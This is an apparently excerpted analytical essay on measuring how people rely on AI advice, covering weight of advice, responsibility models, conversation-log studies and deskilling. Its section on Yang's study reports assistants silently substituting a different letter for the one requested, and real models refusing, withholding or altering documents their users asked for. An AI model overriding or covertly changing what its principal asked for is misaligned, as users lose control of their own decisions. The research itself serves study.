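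Neither method shows why people follow advice. A driver might never obey the app but treat its recommendation as a hint about traffic. If this driver has good reasons to take A on 42% of mornings, has good reasons to take B on 18%, and is undecided and follows the hint on the other 40%, they take A 82% of the time when the app recommends it and 42% of the time when it recommends B. The driver with ε = 0.40 takes A at the same rates. If the undecided driver would choose A on 28 of every 40 undecided mornings without the app, data from the condition with no advice can't distinguish the two drivers either.

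The two drivers differ in what they can guarantee. Bad advice could send the driver who obeys 40% of the time into a lake, but it does much less harm to the driver who uses hints, who gives way only when they have no strong reason to do otherwise.

One way to separate learning from habit is to tell drivers that a coin flip picks the recommendation. Drivers who were learning from the app would then have no reason to follow it, but those who followed it out of habit might continue. The fall in the estimate would be an upper limit on how much of it came from learning, because the announcement might also break the habit.

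### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far somebody moves towards the advice. In a *judge–advisor experiment*, a participant gives an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who guesses that a town is 200 km away, hears an estimate of 300 and settles on 240 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

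If people either adopt the advice completely or ignore it, as in Oberman's mixture, the average weight equals ε. With ε = 0.4, that average is the same as if everybody moved 40% of the way towards the advice. Suppose the town really is 200 km away. The average error is 40 km in both cases, but in the mixture 40% of people are wrong by 100 km, whereas in the other case everybody is wrong by 40 km. If harm grows with the square of the error, the mixture is two and a half times as harmful. A study therefore has to report the distribution of the weights as well as their average.

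The weight of advice doesn't separate compliance from learning either. If the two estimates have independent errors, and the variance of the advisor's errors is 1.5 times that of the participant's, the most accurate way to combine them gives the advice a weight of 0.4. That weight would be too low for a more accurate advisor and too high for a less accurate one, so nobody can tell from the weight alone whether a person relies on advice too much.

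The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the participant's initial estimate. A participant who starts at 290, is advised 300 and ends at 270 has a weight of −2. If the advice matches the initial estimate, the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have made the participant much more confident. The measure suits forecasts better than most conversations with a language model, where the advice is seldom a single number and the person may have no initial answer.

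### The share of uncertainty that automation leaves

A measure from engineering needs no initial judgment. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's *causal responsibility* as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the automation does not account for. When the person makes the final choice, this is

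responsibility = H(person's action, given the automation's output) / H(person's action).

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Responsibility is 0 if the automation's output fully determines what the person does, and 1 if the two are independent. The table applies the formula to the driver who gets random advice and would take A 70% of the time without it.

| ε | Rate of A when advised A | Rate of A when advised B | Responsibility |
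| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Responsibility falls slowly at first, so it is a poor early warning of growing reliance. Douer and Meyer also assume that the probabilities stay the same over time. For the driver whose ε went from 0 to 0.8 halfway through, the pooled data give a responsibility of 0.87, although it was only 0.46 in the second half.

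Outside a randomized experiment, agreement between a person and a machine can also lower the measure even when the machine has no influence. Suppose a doctor and a machine each make the right diagnosis 95% of the time, independently, and the two possible diagnoses are equally common. If the doctor never looks at the machine's output, her ε is 0, but her responsibility under the formula is only 0.45, because the output predicts most of what she decides. This fits the definition, which counts only a person's *unique* contribution.

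Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that identifies targets and needs a human to authorize each attack. They conclude that the human's responsibility is often low even when the human has a major role, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. The same reasoning applies to an operator who watches for faults, which occur 10% of the time, and who considers misses and false alarms equally bad. The operator's own noisy reading would let them judge correctly 69% of the time if faults and normal conditions were equally common.

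A rational operator reports a fault only if the reading is sufficiently more likely under a fault than under normal conditions. Without the machine, the reading has to be 9 times as likely under a fault, because faults are rare. An alarm lowers this threshold and silence raises it. The next table assumes that the machine is equally likely to make an error whether or not there is a fault.

| Machine's error rate | Threshold after an alarm | Threshold after silence | Operator's responsibility | Operator's accuracy |
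| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 | 81 | 0.41 | 93% |
| 1% | 1/11 | 891 | 0.01 | 99% |

With the better machine, the operator can still overrule every alarm but almost never has a good reason to. Their responsibility falls to nearly zero while their decisions improve, so low responsibility alone isn't evidence of a loss. Like the deviation, responsibility measures how much the automation shapes events, not whether the person is better or worse off.

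Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with help from systems of differing ability. Douer and Meyer calculated each participant's responsibility from their choices and asked them to rate their own contribution. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the calculated responsibility and the ratings.

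The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system less than they should have, which made them less accurate and gave them more responsibility than the model predicted. This is some evidence that people do not always defer to a superior machine, even when their fallback skill is weak. However, the experiments compared systems of different quality and did not test whether reliance grows with long-term use.

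### Signs of lost control in real conversations

Conversation logs don't contain randomized advice or a record of what the user thought before receiving it. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, mainly for *disempowerment potential*, meaning situations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not they did. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest from none to severe. Over 95% of the second model's grades on a test set were within one level of a human's.

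The rates differ greatly between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The category closest to ε covers users who hand over decisions that should reflect their values. Some asked for complete messages to a partner, said they would send them word for word and came back for the next instruction. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained evidence that a user had actually acted against their values. Some of these users had sent a message the AI drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations.

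Sharma and colleagues regard these two figures as lower bounds, because most people who regret following advice won't tell the AI. But false positives could also inflate the study's counts. If the grading model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about as many cases of distorted belief as the study found. The researchers caution against treating the rates as precise.

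User ratings would reveal only some of the harm. Users gave fewer thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values, but more to those in which they had adopted distorted beliefs. A developer who relied on complaints would hear from people who regretted a message but miss those who had come to believe in a conspiracy.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, even within the riskiest topics. Growing reliance could explain this trend, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or a greater willingness among users to discuss personal problems. They didn't follow individuals across conversations, so their data can't be used to estimate η or δ.

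It also leaves the fallback unmeasured. Someone who sends an AI-drafted message may have been about to write much the same thing, in which case the advice changed little. Benchmarks of how well assistants support users' agency, such as the 2025 HumanAgencyBench, are even further from measuring ε, because nobody acts on the assistant's answers. They score the answers themselves, so they can be used to describe the channel.

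### When the assistant changes what the person asked for

A randomized experiment can measure what people do, even when the advisor is a conversational assistant. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that hold users to positions they took earlier in a conversation. In the main experiment, 360 people each managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and used an AI assistant to write a letter recommending the startup to other investors. A major investor then pulled out, and every participant chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment.

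Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and assigned participants at random to different versions. One version wrote the cancellation letter. Another wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. The others first questioned the decision, openly resisted it or asked whether the participant wanted to hear the assistant's view, then wrote the cancellation letter if the participant insisted.

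| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation | Sent the suspension | Sent nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the letter requested | 88.3% | 0 | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 0 | 53.2% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55.0% | 0 | 45.0% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0 | 40.4% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 60.7% | 0 | 39.3% |
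| Substituted a suspension letter | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

With the obedient assistant as the baseline, these figures put the advisor's deviation, measured as total variation distance, at 0.77 for the substituted letter and 0.42 for the assistant that cited the participant's earlier reasons. Oberman's baseline would require people who wrote the letter without an assistant, and nobody did. Using the obedient assistant instead separates the effect of the assistant's behaviour from the effect of having one.

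A log of completed tasks would not have shown the larger of these effects, since almost as many people sent a letter under substitution as under obedience. If the log counted any letter sent as a goal attained, it would also inflate the satisfaction floor. Participants rated the substituting assistant about the same as the obedient one on whether it had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

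The effect on their preferences is harder to determine. After the exchange, 70.0% of those who got the substituted letter said they wanted to suspend the investment, but so did 43.3% of those whose assistant had obeyed. Random assignment lets us attribute the difference of about 27 percentage points to the assistant. Without the obedient group for comparison, we might have mistaken the whole 70.0% for preference drift.

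Of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel, which contradicted the letter they had sent. The 34 may have read the letter and agreed with it, or adjusted their stated wishes to match what they had sent. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

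The setting probably made substitution easier, because participants couldn't edit the letter and had no real money at stake. They could ask for changes, though, and anyone who pointed out that the letter should cancel the investment got a correct one. The guaranteed value doesn't account for this chance to recover, because it keeps ε fixed.

Yang also tested whether real models behave this way. Six models each discussed an employee's dismissal with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter or an announcement. GPT-5.5 wrote what the executive asked for in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. When five of the models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied every time.

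Even when the six models complied, they sometimes made changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or a more conciliatory tone. This happened in 71 of the 197 documents they produced. In another scenario, a company founder decided during the conversation not to go public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses announced that decision, while 36 announced a pause or a delay and the rest withheld the email. Yang designed these conversations to create a conflict, so the figures don't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

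The experiment measures the effect of one message, so it doesn't show how often people would accept substituted letters after being fooled by one. It also reveals a gap in the mixture model. The assistant wrote a suspension into a letter that participants had requested, without ever recommending one, so anyone who sent the letter without noticing the change wasn't following advice in the usual sense.

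### Measuring what people can still do alone

The unaided rate from the randomized estimator can be a poor guide to how people would manage without the advisor. Suppose a driver knows 60% of the junctions on their routes. At those junctions they ignore the app and take the right road 95% of the time. At the rest they always follow the app, but would choose correctly half of the time on their own. If the app gives right and wrong directions at random, the driver takes the right road 97% of the time when the app is right and 57% when it is wrong. The estimator returns ε = 0.40 and an unaided rate of 95%. If the app stopped working, the driver would be right only 77% of the time.

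The error arises because people choose when to rely on themselves, and they tend to do so where they are most competent. Measuring fallback skill therefore requires withdrawing the advisor at times the person doesn't choose. A single such test doesn't show that the advisor caused a loss of skill. Suppose drivers who adopt an app could find their way unaided 90% of the time beforehand and 60% a year later, while drivers who never used one went from 90% to 85% because the city changed its road layout. The app accounts for at most 25 of the 30 percentage points, and for less if people whose skills were already fading are more likely to adopt it.

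The best-known field evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

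This is evidence about the fallback. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, doctors who stopped listening to the AI would still find about a fifth fewer patients with adenomas than before. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop. The study also doesn't measure ε, since it leaves out how often doctors followed the AI when they had it.

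Withdrawal tests also have to distinguish people who can no longer do a task from people who no longer try. The 2026 paper *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* names both effects in its title. In Oberman's terms, giving up early changes the default policy, while losing the ability also lowers the best unaided plan. Paying some participants for correct answers would help separate the two effects. If former users do as well as everyone else when paid but worse when unpaid, they still have the skill but have lost the habit of using it, so their guaranteed value is unchanged.
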